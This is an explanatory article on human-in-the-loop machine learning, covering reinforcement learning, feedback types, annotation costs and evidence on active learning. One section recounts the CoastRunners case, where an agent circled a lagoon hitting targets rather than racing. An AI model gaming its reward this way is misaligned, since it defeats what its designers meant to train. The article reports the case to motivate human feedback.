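# Human-in-the-loop machine learning: training models with human labels, feedback and corrections

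## What human-in-the-loop learning is, and the problems it is meant to solve

Human-in-the-loop learning is a way of training machine learning models in which people give input repeatedly during training, and the model's current state affects what they see or are asked. For example, a radiologist might label the scans for which a partly trained classifier's predictions are least certain. Another example is an operator who takes control of a robot arm just before it knocks over a glass, if the arm's control program then learns from the intervention. Training a model on photographs that someone labelled years earlier does not count, because the model had no influence on which photographs people looked at.

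Researchers propose human-in-the-loop learning to address problems with two kinds of machine learning. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, can be slow, can do damage while the program learns, and can lead it to pursue the wrong goal. Supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labeled with the right answers, needs more labels than people can cheaply supply.

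### Training a model versus approving its decisions

The phrase "human in the loop" has another meaning, common in law and engineering. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) defines a human-in-the-loop system as one that takes no action until a person approves it. With a human "on the loop", the machine acts independently while a person monitors its status and offers guidance, and with the human "out of the loop", it acts alone. None of these arrangements requires the machine to learn, so an official could approve an algorithm's decisions for ten years without changing the algorithm.

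In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) think "loop" is the wrong word for that kind of approval. In a robot's control system, information flows from sensors to a controller and instructions flow back to the motors, forming a path that returns to where it began. A system that scores loan applications has no such path. They accept the word for interactive machine learning, where a person's feedback returns to the model and changes it. For everything else, they propose asking whether the person acts during training or during inference, when the finished model produces its outputs.

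They worry that the vague phrase makes weak oversight look strong. For instance, the EU's data protection regulation attaches some rights of explanation only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so adding a nominal human reviewer can remove that protection. They also cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of over a hundred studies, which found that combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, with losses in decision tasks and gains in creative ones. Those results concern people working alongside finished models, so they are not evidence for or against training with human input.

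Developers of large language models have trained them partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's judgements of outputs as the training signal. The models learned from this feedback before release, and the resulting products are widely used. Wilson and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe interactive learning systems as nowhere near deployment in high-stakes settings.

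Systems also differ in whether the AI or the human makes the decisions. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a video recommender with a program that advises a physician. Users can correct the recommender, but it still chooses which video to show. The advisory program suggests that a diabetic patient avoid oral steroids, and the physician weighs that advice against the patient's pain and writes the prescription. The paper calls only the recommender "human-in-the-loop". It calls the advisory program "AI-in-the-loop" because the medical practice would exist without the software.

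People can have authority over a model's decisions without the model learning from them, but the two can also be combined. If a hospital retrains its advisory model on physicians' overrides, and the retrained model then flags different cases for them, the physicians have kept their authority and also joined a learning loop. Some papers don't separate the two. *Closing the AI-Loop* (Stübinger and Grosch, 2026) counts human involvement in training, validation or decision-making as human-in-the-loop. The narrower sense, which covers only training, is the useful one for asking how much data human input saves.

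### Who controls the loop

*Human-in-the-loop machine learning* (Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira and colleagues, 2023) divides the field, in that narrower sense, by who controls the learning process. In active learning, the system keeps control and selects the examples for people to label. In interactive machine learning, control moves back and forth between the system and a user, who looks at the model's errors and decides what to show it next. In machine teaching, a domain expert controls the process, choosing what to teach and in what form, much as a programmer breaks a problem into parts.

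The term "interactive machine learning" dates from Fails and Olsen's 2003 paper of the same name, which introduced Crayons, a tool for people with no knowledge of image processing. Users painted on a picture to train a program to separate foreground from background. In *Power to the People*, Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014) gave the idea its usual description, in which model updates are rapid (the model changes at once), focused (one aspect of it changes) and incremental (no single update changes it much).

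They contrast this with a project in which machine learning specialists grouped protein structures for biochemists. The specialists would compute a grouping, meet with the biochemists, hear that two proteins did not belong together, adjust the parameters and call another meeting. The team eventually wrote algorithms that let people try many groupings in a single sitting. Both versions used expert feedback, and the improvement came from acting on it sooner.

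### Reinforcement learning from the beginning

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, without giving it the right answers. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward over time.

For example, a robot might start on square 1 of a five-square corridor. It can step left or right, but a wall blocks it from going left of square 1. Reaching the charger on square 5 earns a reward of 1 and ends the attempt; every other step earns 0. The state is the square the robot stands on, and "always step right" is one possible policy.

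A value function gives the total reward the agent can expect from each state onwards if it follows its policy, usually with later rewards counting for less. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9, then under the policy "always step right", square 4 has a value of 1, square 3 has 0.9, square 2 has 0.81 and square 1 has 0.729.

The robot does not know these numbers and has to estimate them. One standard method starts every estimate at 0 and, after a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ with reward $r$, applies

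$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + 0.9\,V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

where $\alpha$ sets how far one experience moves the estimate. Let $\alpha$ be 0.5 and suppose the robot happens to walk straight to the charger each time. The first walk raises square 4 to 0.5 and leaves the other squares at 0. The second raises square 3 to 0.225. Square 1 stays at 0 until the fourth walk, because each walk carries knowledge of the charger back by only one square.

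The agent also needs to explore by trying actions whose results it does not yet know, including ones that currently look worse. If the wall were replaced with a small reward of 0.2 that also ended the attempt, a robot that found this reward first, and from then on always took the best action it knew, would keep collecting 0.2 and never find the charger. A robot that explored all the time would find the charger but then wander off. Stübinger and Grosch describe this tension between exploring and exploiting what is already known as the central difficulty of learning by reward.

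### Three ways it breaks

Rewards may be too rare to learn from. With the wall back in place and four moves allowed, a robot that chooses each move by coin toss has a one in 16 chance of reaching the charger. If the charger is 20 steps away and the robot is allowed 20 moves, the chance falls to one in 1,048,576. Until the first success, every reward is 0 and the update rule has no reward to pass back. Real agents explore less crudely, but the difficulty grows in the same way whenever success takes a long run of correct actions.

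Exploration may also be too dangerous or too slow. A bad action in a simulator wastes only a little computing time, but a physical robot may break things before it learns which actions to avoid. Even harmless failures take time. A million one-minute attempts would take about two years without a pause. *OHP-RL* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, describes work that adds human takeovers to reinforcement learning so that the robot can keep improving while its exploration stays safe.

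The reward may also leave out what the designer wanted. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) gives the standard example, an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim to be finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the race. Instead, the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, its average score was 20 percent above that of human players.

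This is reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what the reward was meant to measure. When rewards are rare, designers often add intermediate ones, a practice known as shaping, so that the agent gets some signal before it finishes the task. These added rewards can cause reward hacking. DeepMind (2020) treats the boat's targets as an example, in which the intermediate rewards changed the best policy from racing to circling.

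One form of shaping avoids the trap by giving every state a number, called its potential, and rewarding the agent for the change in potential at each step. In the corridor, the potential could be the number of the square, so a step right earns 1 and a step left loses 1. If we ignore the discount for delay, the extra rewards on any path that returns to its starting point add up to zero, so the agent gains nothing by circling. But the designer needs a sensible potential for every state, which for a complicated task is close to already knowing the solution.

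Clark and Amodei suggested human input as a solution. An agent that imitated human players would race, since nearly all of them do, and a very small amount of feedback on the agent's behaviour might have been enough to stop it circling. They did not test this.

### The annotation bottleneck

A simpler problem with supervised learning is that somebody has to produce the answers. For language models, part of this problem was solved because people had already written the text. In *How to Train Your Robot*, Potter (2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI of about 300 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of good, accessible text, and points out that robotics has no comparable stock. Robotics data often come from teleoperation, in which a person steers a real robot through a task while the system records data from its cameras and joints. Every hour of recording requires a robot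 and a person. The controls are clumsy, operators often can't feel what the robot touches, and Potter reports that only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

Companies still pay people to produce training data for humanoid robots. A robot centre in Wuhan, which Xinhua's *AI trainers help boost humanoid robotics industry in Wuhan* (2026) described in November, employs 40 trainers on a site of more than 3,000 square metres. It produces over 20,000 usable pieces of data a day, which is about 500 per trainer, or roughly one a minute over an eight-hour shift. The work can be monotonous. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes an operator who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee.

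After recording, the Wuhan data still go through review, cleaning and annotation before any model is trained on them, which adds to the cost. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) cites an unnamed industry expert who put the cost of preparing robot-training footage at 500 to 700 yuan an hour, against about 100 yuan to capture it. One anonymous estimate is weak evidence for the exact ratio, but it fits the general complaint that raw recordings cost less than the work of preparing them.

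Most of this is not yet human-in-the-loop learning. As Xinhua describes the centre, people record first and models train afterwards. The argument for a loop is that the same 40 people would improve the model more if what they recorded next depended on its current failures. After a thousand recordings of coffee being made well, the model learns very little from another one.

### One turn of the loop

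Crayons is a small example of the whole cycle. The program marks every pixel in a photograph of a hand as hand or background. The user sees that it has made mistakes along the edges of the fingers and paints a few strokes there. The painted pixels become new labelled training examples. The program retrains and marks the photograph again. The remaining mistakes are now somewhere else, so the user paints the next strokes there.

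Training a reinforcement learning agent can follow the same loop with different parts. The agent acts, a person presses a key to signal whether the action was good or bad, and the signal is added to the reward or replaces it. This changes the agent's policy, which leads it to situations it had never reached before, and the person then judges what it does there.

That last link, from the changed model to the next query, distinguishes a loop from ordinary data collection. It also makes loops hard to study, because a researcher cannot fairly test a new method by replaying the answers people gave to an old one. A different learner would have asked different questions. The person changes too. Amershi and colleagues describe a professional cellist who tried to train a program to recognise her bowing gestures and discovered from its errors that her bowing was less precise than she had believed.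 They conclude that researchers cannot study such a system in isolation from its user. The alternative is to replace the person with a program, called a simulated teacher. This makes experiments cheaper but relies on assumptions about how people behave.

### Five kinds of input

People can put five main kinds of input into a loop, listed here roughly in order of how much each asks of them.

| Input | What the person does | What the learner receives |
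|---|---|---|
| Label | Names the right answer for one example | A training example |
| Score | Rates what the agent has just done | A number to predict, or to use as reward |
| Comparison | Picks the better of two outputs or behaviours | An ordering, from which a model can infer scores |
| Corrected action | Gives the action the agent should have taken | A situation paired with an action to copy |
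| Takeover | Drives the agent until the trouble has passed | A stretch of good behaviour, and a sign that the policy was failing |

The order is loose, because labelling a rare tumour takes a specialist and nudging a joystick may not. But the feedback in the lower rows generally takes more skill and closer attention to give, and it carries more information. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. A corrected action for an arm with seven joints, each of which can take 100 positions, can carry up to about 46 bits.

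Skill matters because a person may recognise good work without being able to do it. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey, recommends asking people who aren't experts in the task to compare two attempts, and notes that even experts cannot supply a correction in every situation. *CueLearner* (2025) uses a compromise called relative feedback, in which the person gives a multiple-choice hint about how the action should change. The hint is more informative than a score but doesn't require the person to work out the best action.

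Richer kinds of feedback also contain the information in simpler ones. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a correction as a change $\Delta\xi$ to a stretch of behaviour $\xi$ such that the person prefers $\xi + \Delta\xi$ to $\xi$. Every correction is therefore also a comparison, and a learner can use it as either. Similarly, a takeover implies a low score for whatever the agent was about to do. The paper treats a demonstration, which is a recording of a person doing the task, as independent of anything the agent has done. The table therefore omits demonstrations, which people often record before the loop starts and which become part of it only when people choose what to demonstrate based on the learner's failures.

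Language-model agents get some of this input without asking for it. *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (2025) describes a method that infers a user's preferences from their edits to text the agent wrote.

### Two budgets

Sample complexity is the amount of data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. In human-in-the-loop learning, two kinds of data count towards it. Environment steps are the actions the agent takes in a simulator or in the world. The human budget is the labels, comparisons, corrections or hours that people supply.

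A method can reduce the number of environment steps by using more human input, or the reverse. In the long corridor, the coin-tossing robot needs no human input, but it takes on average about a million attempts of 20 steps each, or about 21 million environment steps, to reach the charger for the first time. If a person calls out "right" at each square, the robot gets there in 20 steps with 20 human inputs. Which method is better depends on how easy the steps and the inputs are to obtain. Steps in a simulator take very little compute, while human inputs take up a person's time. On a real robot, 20 inputs are far easier to obtain than 21 million steps.

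An agent that learns only from human scores needs people to keep scoring its behaviour. *CueLearner* observes that access to a reward from the environment also reduces the human data an agent needs. A reward model, which learns from human feedback to predict how good people would judge a behaviour to be, reduces it further. Once trained, it can score any number of new steps without more human input, though it also repeats its errors at that scale. When a person supervises constantly, human time increases with environment steps. A robot that takes ten actions a second uses 36,000 environment steps and one person-hour every hour. A claim that a method "needs half the data" is therefore unclear unless it specifies whether the data is measured in environment steps or human input.

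### How far labellers agree

A human budget also buys answers of uneven quality, and the usual first check is whether two people give the same ones. Raw agreement can mislead when one answer is much commoner than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two labellers agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each kept the same proportions of answers but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

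Suppose two people screen 100 comments for abuse. Each marks 90 as harmless, and they agree on 90 of the 100. By chance they would both say "harmless" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of comments and both say "abusive" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 percent, so $p_e$ is 0.82. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. It is this low because, although they agree on 85 harmless comments, they agree on only 5 abusive ones, half of the 10 that each flagged. If each had marked 50 comments as abusive, the same 90 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8.

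A third labeller who marked everything harmless without reading it would agree with either of them 90 percent of the time but have a kappa of exactly 0. Kappa therefore detects that kind of carelessness, but it cannot detect a mistake that two labellers share, because shared mistakes count as agreement.

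## Choosing which examples people should label

Active learning tries to get more out of a labelling budget by letting the model choose which examples people label. This relies on some examples teaching the model more than others. A spam filter, for instance, may learn more from a message unlike any it has seen than from its thousandth lottery scam. Choosing well can in theory cut the number of labels needed from a thousand to ten, but in practice the savings over labelling a random sample range from large to none.

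### The pool-based loop

In the most common version, pool-based active learning, the learner starts with a large pool of unlabelled examples and works through it in rounds. Munjal, Hayat and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks*, set out the loop roughly like this:

1. People label a small random sample, the seed set.
2. The model trains on the labelled examples.
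3. A scoring rule rates every example still in the pool.
4. People label the highest-scoring examples, which move from the pool to the training set.
5. The model trains again, often from scratch, and the loop returns to step 3.

The seed labels are needed because an untrained model's scores are meaningless. The loop ends when the budget runs out or the model is accurate enough. For *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP*, Romberg, Schröder and colleagues (2025) surveyed people who work on language processing and collected details of 33 projects that used active learning with human annotators. Of these, 39 percent stopped when the budget ran out and 30 percent stopped after testing the model on a separate set of trusted labels.

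Most research on active learning simulates the annotator. Researchers take a dataset that people have already labelled, hide the labels and reveal each one when the learner queries it. The simulation always returns the recorded label, so it leaves out the difficulty real annotators have with hard examples. When Romberg and colleagues asked users of active learning about obstacles, the most common answer was the difficulty of labelling hard cases, which are the ones active learning tends to pick.

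### Scoring the pool

Uncertainty sampling, the most popular scoring rule, picks the examples for which the model's prediction is least certain. One way to measure this is to look at the probability of the model's favourite label and pick the examples where it is lowest. Another is entropy:

$$H[y \mid x] = -\sum_j p(y_j \mid x)\,\log_2 p(y_j \mid x)$$

where $p(y_j \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to label $y_j$ for example $x$. If a spam filter gives one message a 95 percent chance of being spam, the entropy is 0.29 bits. If it gives another message a 60 percent chance, the entropy is 0.97 bits, so a person gets the second message to label. With two possible labels, both measures rank examples in the same order. With three they can differ: probabilities of 50, 50 and 0 percent have a lower maximum than 55, 22.5 and 22.5 percent, but the second set has the higher entropy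 (1.44 bits against 1).

Query by committee trains several models and picks the examples on which they disagree. A simple measure of disagreement is the variation ratio, $1 - f/C$, where $C$ is the number of models and $f$ is the number that vote for the most popular label. If five models split three to two, the ratio is 0.4, and if they all agree it is 0. Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, used a finer measure for classifying text. They trained ten models on different random resamples of the labelled data and calculated how far each model's probabilities $P_c$ lay from the committee's average $\bar P$:

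$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_j P_c(y_j \mid x)\,\log\frac{P_c(y_j \mid x)}{\bar P(y_j \mid x)}$$

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, started from a more basic question, which is how much a label would tell us about the model's parameters. After training on labelled data $D$, many settings of the parameters $\theta$ remain plausible, and a good query is one whose answer should rule out a lot of them. Measuring uncertainty over the parameters directly is usually intractable because there are so many. But the expected gain in information about the parameters equals a quantity that involves only the uncertainty of labels:

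$$I[y;\theta \mid x, D] = H[y \mid x, D] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta \mid D)}\big[H[y \mid x, \theta]\big]$$

The first term is the entropy of the prediction after averaging over the plausible settings. The second is the average entropy of each setting's prediction. The difference is large when the settings give confident predictions that disagree with each other, which is why the method is called Bayesian active learning by disagreement, or BALD.

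Suppose a model has to decide whether handwritten digits are fours or nines. For a smudged digit, every plausible setting of the model gives a 50 percent chance of a nine. For a digit in an unfamiliar style, half the settings give 95 percent and the other half give 5 percent. The average prediction is 50 percent in both cases, so uncertainty sampling ranks the two digits equally. BALD gives the smudged digit a score of 1 − 1 = 0 bits and the unfamiliar one a score of 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits. Labeling the smudged digit would teach the model nothing because every setting gives both labels the same probability, whereas labeling the unfamiliar one would make half of the settings much less plausible.

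The committee formula above computes the same quantity, with the committee's members standing in for the plausible settings. For a neural network, it takes less computation to run one trained model many times, randomly switching off some of its units each time (a technique called dropout), and treat each run as a committee member. Houlsby and colleagues also extended BALD to pairs of items, so that it can be used to choose which comparisons people should make.

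### Why batches need variety

The formulas so far score one example at a time. In practice people label in batches, because retraining a large model after every label takes too long and booking a radiologist for one scan at a time is impractical. Simply choosing the ten examples with the highest scores can waste most of the batch. If one unfamiliar digit has a high score, nine near-copies of it will too, and labeling those nine adds little once the first is labeled.

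Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, demonstrated this with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They included every training image three times, with a little random noise added to each copy, and had the learner pick ten images per round. BALD did worse than random choice. Their alternative scores the batch as a whole, by how much all its labels together would reveal about the parameters:

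$$I[y_1,\dots,y_b;\theta \mid x_1,\dots,x_b, D]$$

Information that two examples share counts only once. Checking every possible batch is infeasible, so the algorithm picks the best single example, then repeatedly adds the example that contributes the most new information. A batch built this way provably scores at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 percent, of the best possible batch's score. On the ordinary MNIST images, the algorithm typically needed 90 labels to reach 90 percent accuracy and 200 to reach 95 percent, while BALD needed 120 and 250.

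Other methods ignore the model's uncertainty and look only for coverage. The core-set method picks examples so that no unlabelled example is far from a labelled one. Google's GIST algorithm aims to select a subset that is both varied and useful (Zadimoghaddam and Fahrbach, 2026, *Introducing GIST*).

### Ten labels instead of a thousand

Active learning helps most when the learner is searching for a single boundary. For example, 1,000 photographs might show a piece of fruit as it ripens, in the order they were taken. A person can label any of them "ripe" or "unripe", and the learner has to find where the label changes. The boundary could be in any of 1,001 places, including before the first photograph, if the fruit is ripe from the start, and after the last, if it never ripens.

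The learner first queries the middle photograph. If the answer is "ripe", the boundary cannot come later, which rules out about half of the positions. The learner then queries the middle of what remains. Each answer halves the possibilities, and because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, ten labels are always enough.

A person who labels the photographs in random order can't know the boundary's exact position until they have labelled the two photographs on either side of it. This takes 667 labels on average, and about 975 for a 95 percent chance of success.

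Dasgupta (2005), in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning*, uses this kind of boundary to show how large the gap can be. To reach an error rate of $\epsilon$, random labelling needs a number of labels proportional to $1/\epsilon$, while binary search needs a number proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)$. Halving the permitted error doubles the number of labels for random labelling but adds only one for binary search. This exponential saving made active learning attractive to theorists.

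### Why the saving does not hold in general

The large saving from choosing examples disappears with a small change to the problem. Suppose the 1,000 photographs come from a camera beside an animal trail and form 100 consecutive blocks of ten frames, with a fox in every frame of exactly one block. A "no fox" label now rules out one block, not half of the possibilities. A learner that tries one frame from each block needs about 50 labels on average to find the fox, while random labelling needs about 91, so choosing still helps, but by less than a factor of two.

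Dasgupta proves the general version. When the positive examples might occupy any one of many small, separate regions, every strategy for choosing queries must check a large share of them, so the number of labels is again proportional to $1/\epsilon$. The same happens for points on a circle when a straight line separates the two classes and may cut off only a thin slice. If the line has to pass through the centre, each class gets half of the circle and the exponential saving returns. It also returns when the slice is large, since a few random labels will hit it and binary search can then find its edges. The saving therefore depends on where the true boundary lies, which is unknown in advance.

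Many practical tasks involve rare classes. Abusive comments, fraudulent payments and tumours each make up a small share of what people would have to look through, and finding the first few can take most of the effort.

Label noise causes a different problem because binary search never goes back. If the first answer about the fruit is wrong, the learner throws away the half that contains the boundary. If a labeller makes mistakes 10 percent of the time, the chance that all ten answers are right is only 35 percent. Asking five people each time and taking the majority raises this to 92 percent but requires 50 labels. That assumes their mistakes are independent and equally likely for every fruit. But people disagree most about fruit that is nearly ripe, and most of binary search's queries are about such fruit.

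Theoretical results are more encouraging than these examples suggest. Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, recount that without label noise, active learning had proved essentially no better than random labelling in the worst case for most model classes of interest. They then studied Tsybakov noise, a standard model that limits how much of the data can have labels close to a coin toss. They proved that, except at the extremes of this model, the best active learner always needs fewer labels in the worst case than the best learner using randomly chosen examples, once the accuracy target is strict enough. Their algorithm repeats queries, as the five labellers above do, but limits how many it makes on points that are too noisy to settle. However, the guaranteed reduction in labels can be far from exponential.

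They also found that when noise is low, the difficulty depends on what they call the star number. This is the size of the largest set of points where some classifier has, for each point, a rival that disagrees with it on that point and no other in the set. The star number is 2 for the fruit, because moving the boundary one step can change the label of either the photograph on its left or the one on its right. The star number has no limit for an animal that may appear in any stretch of frames, because the classifier "no fox anywhere" has a separate rival for every frame, which labels only that frame as containing a fox.

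### Google's ad-safety study

Google's ad-safety teams have to find ads that break its policies. Such ads can be rare and hard to label consistently. Clickbait, for example, makes up less than 1 percent of the ads Google serves. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, August 2025) describes an active learning method for choosing which ads experts should label.

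A large language model first reads a description of the policy and labels each ad in a huge set as clickbait or benign. It makes many mistakes because nobody has trained it for the task yet. The system then groups similar ads within each label. Where a clickbait group overlaps a benign one, the model has probably confused the two, so the system looks there for pairs of very similar ads with opposite labels and sends them to experts. If there are too many pairs, it favours those that cover more of the range of ads, so that the experts label examples that are varied as well as uncertain. The system fine-tunes the model on a random part of the experts' labels and tests it on the rest. It repeats the process until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or stops improving.

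The experiment used two small versions of Google's Gemini model, with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters, and two tasks, one harder than the other. For comparison, they also fine-tuned each model on about 100,000 labels from crowdworkers. With the new method, the easier task took six rounds and about 400 expert-labelled training examples (the post also gives 450), and the harder one took five rounds and about 250. The results are Cohen's kappas for agreement between the model and the experts:

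| Task | Model size | Trained on about 100,000 crowd labels | Trained on 250 to 450 expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 1.8 billion | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Easier | 3.25 billion | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Harder | 1.8 billion | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Harder | 3.25 billion | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The larger model improved by 55 to 65 percent, and the smaller one did about as well with a few hundred labels as with 100,000. Neither came close to the experts, whose agreement with one another, measured by kappa, was 0.81 on the easier task and 0.78 on the harder one.

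The "10,000x" in the title refers to production systems with bigger models, which Krause and Chang say have used up to four orders of magnitude less data at the same or better quality. They give no dataset sizes or kappas for those systems, so the claim is hard to assess. The reduction in this experiment was smaller, from 100,000 labels to between 250 and 450, or about 220 to 400 times. Counting the 150 to 250 examples that the experts labelled for testing, it was about 150 to 250 times.

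Even the smaller reduction cannot all be due to choosing better examples, because crowdworkers labelled the large datasets and experts labelled the small ones. The crowdworkers' agreement with the experts (kappa) was only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one, so the comparison models learned from labels that the experts would often have rejected. Krause and Chang stress this, and write that their method reliably beats crowdsourced data only when kappa among the experts is above about 0.8.

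The mix of examples changed too. About 5 percent of the crowd-labelled ads were violations, compared with about 40 percent of the expert-labelled ones. The same process selected the test ads and the expert-labelled training ads, so the new method trained its models on a mix closer to the test. A model's kappa may also differ a lot between deliberately confusing ads and ordinary ones.

The study shows that a few hundred careful labels can replace 100,000 careless ones, but not how much of that result came from choosing which ads to label. To measure that, the team would have needed experts to label a few hundred ads chosen at random, either from the whole set or from within each of the model's two preliminary labels to make sure the rare class was included.

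### Comparisons with random choice

Other researchers have compared chosen examples with random ones while holding the quality of the labels fixed, and their results are much less impressive. Lowell and colleagues tested three scoring rules on four text-classification datasets, such as film reviews and questions sorted by topic. They used a support vector machine, an older and simpler method, and two neural networks (a convolutional network and an LSTM). Each run began with a random 2.5 percent of the pool, and they averaged the results of ten runs.

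In 75 percent of the combinations of model, dataset and training-set size, at least one scoring rule beat random choice. But a team starting a real project has to pick one rule in advance. Individual rules beat random choice only 60.9 percent of the time, and the best rule varied from dataset to dataset. A team could find the best rule by comparing it with a large random sample, but that would require the labels that active learning was meant to avoid.

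They also tested whether examples chosen by one model are useful for training another, since labels are expensive and datasets often stay in use after the original model has been replaced. The second model did better with these examples than with random ones only 37.5 percent of the time. On one set of customer reviews, a convolutional network reached 74.1 percent accuracy with random examples and 74.8 percent with examples it had chosen itself by uncertainty sampling, but only 71.5 percent with examples chosen by an LSTM. A company that chooses examples to suit its current model may therefore get worse results from its next model than if it had chosen them at random.

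Active learning did better at tagging the names of people, places and organisations in text, where it consistently beat random choice, including when one model reused another's data. The gains were mostly below two points. Active learning may have helped here because most words in a sentence are not names, so random sentences contain many labels of little use.

Mittal, Tatarchenko and colleagues (2019), in *Parting with Illusions about Deep Active Learning*, tested whether active learning still helps alongside modern training techniques. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, standard sets of small photographs in 10 and 100 categories. With plain training on CIFAR-10, the best active learning method beat random choice by 3.2 percentage points. They then added data augmentation, which trains the model on altered copies of each image, such as flipped or cropped ones. Every method improved a great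 deal, and the active learning methods scored within 0.4 points of one another.

A bigger gain came from semi-supervised learning, which also trains the model on the unlabelled pool, for example by penalising it when it classifies an image and an altered copy differently. With labels for 5,000 randomly chosen images, it did almost as well as active learning with 20,000 labels. The comparison is fair because active learning also needs the unlabelled pool, but normally uses it only to pick which examples to label. Adding active learning to semi-supervised training gained at most 0.7 points on CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 some combinations did worse than random choice.

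Active learning did no better with small budgets, where each label matters most. When the learner could query only 250 CIFAR-10 images a round, up to 2,000 in total, no active learning method consistently beat random choice, and some did considerably worse. Mittal and colleagues speculate that chosen examples give the model a distorted picture of the data, and that with few labels this harm outweighs the benefit of the extra information. They also tested active learning for outlining objects in photographs, where a label takes about 33 clicks instead of one. Uncertainty sampling beat random choice by about 1.1 points with ordinary training, but random choice was best when the model also learned from unlabelled images.

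Munjal and colleagues suspected that some published gains were due to luck. They noticed that two earlier papers had reported accuracies 13 points apart for random choice, with the same dataset and settings. A new method can look good because researchers badly trained the models they compared it with. For every method, Munjal and colleagues trained 25 models, five from each of five seed sets, and found that chance variation in accuracy had a standard deviation of 1 to 2.5 points, as large as many published gains. With 30 percent of CIFAR-10 labelled, random choice averaged 80.36 percent accuracy and the best active learning method averaged 80.25 percent. No method differed significantly from random choice.

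They then improved the training with stronger augmentation and by averaging several snapshots of the model. This raised accuracy far more than choosing which examples to label. With randomly chosen examples, the improved training reached 86.2 percent accuracy from 20 percent of the data, while the ordinary training reached 82.6 percent from 40 percent. Two active learning methods slightly outperformed random selection on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, but the team had the resources for only one run of each, so those gains may also be chance.

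The two image studies share a limitation. CIFAR images are clean, and CIFAR-10 has the same number in every category, so a random sample is already a good one. In fraud or clickbait detection, a random sample would contain few positives. Munjal and colleagues ran one test with unequal categories and again found no clear advantage for active learning, but the imbalance was mild. The largest of the 100 categories was only about four and a half times the size of the smallest, whereas harmless ads outnumber clickbait by more than 99 to one.

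### Recent benchmarks

Newer results are also mixed and depend partly on the kind of data. *An Expanded Benchmark that Rediscovers and Affirms the Edge of Uncertainty Sampling* (2023) compared methods on tabular data and favoured the simplest, uncertainty sampling. *Active transfer learning for structural health monitoring* (2025) tested models that transfer what they have learned about one structure to another. With the same number of labels, uncertainty sampling improved these models faster than random choice and left them more accurate at the end.

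Whether active learning helps can depend on how error is measured. *Stream-Based Active Learning with Cooperative Neural Networks for Data-Efficient Partial Inverse Design* (2026) applied it to the design of a car-window seal, using a model that predicts numbers instead of categories. With about 76,000 chosen labels, the model reached an R² of 0.984, slightly better than the 0.976 from training on all 886,215. R² gives extra weight to large errors. Average absolute error does not, and on that measure the chosen examples did worse than 60,000 random ones (0.063 against 0.050). Active learning had reduced the worst mistakes but made the typical prediction slightly less accurate, which might be a good trade only for something like a safety-critical part.

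*Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), which reviews methods for tasks such as identifying species in recordings, calls leaving out a random baseline "a critical flaw". It also argues, for the reason Munjal and colleagues gave, that a single random run is not enough. It recommends reporting the number of labels a method needs as a fraction of the number random choice needs to reach the same accuracy. One strategy that looked only for variety scored exactly 1.0 on this measure, so it saved no labels. The paper says active learning may do no better than random choice, or may do worse, when there are very few starting labels, when batches are large, or when new data differ from the training data, and many real projects start with all three conditions.

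### Whether language models have made it unnecessary

Most people who do this work don't think language models have made active learning obsolete, even though these models can classify text from a written instruction without labelled examples. Romberg and colleagues' survey received 144 complete responses between December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 138 respondents who had ever run short of labelled data, 80 percent agreed that many problems would still need supervised learning, and 94 percent agreed that a lack of labelled data still held it back. Only 30 percent thought that generating training data with AI was a workable solution for their own tasks.

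Respondents who had used active learning judged 91 percent of their recent projects successful, but rated active learning itself as effective in only 67 percent. Even so, 28 of the 33 said they would use it again. Their complaints were about poor tools, the work of setting it up, and not knowing in advance how much it would save. Respondents to a similar survey in 2009 raised much the same problems.

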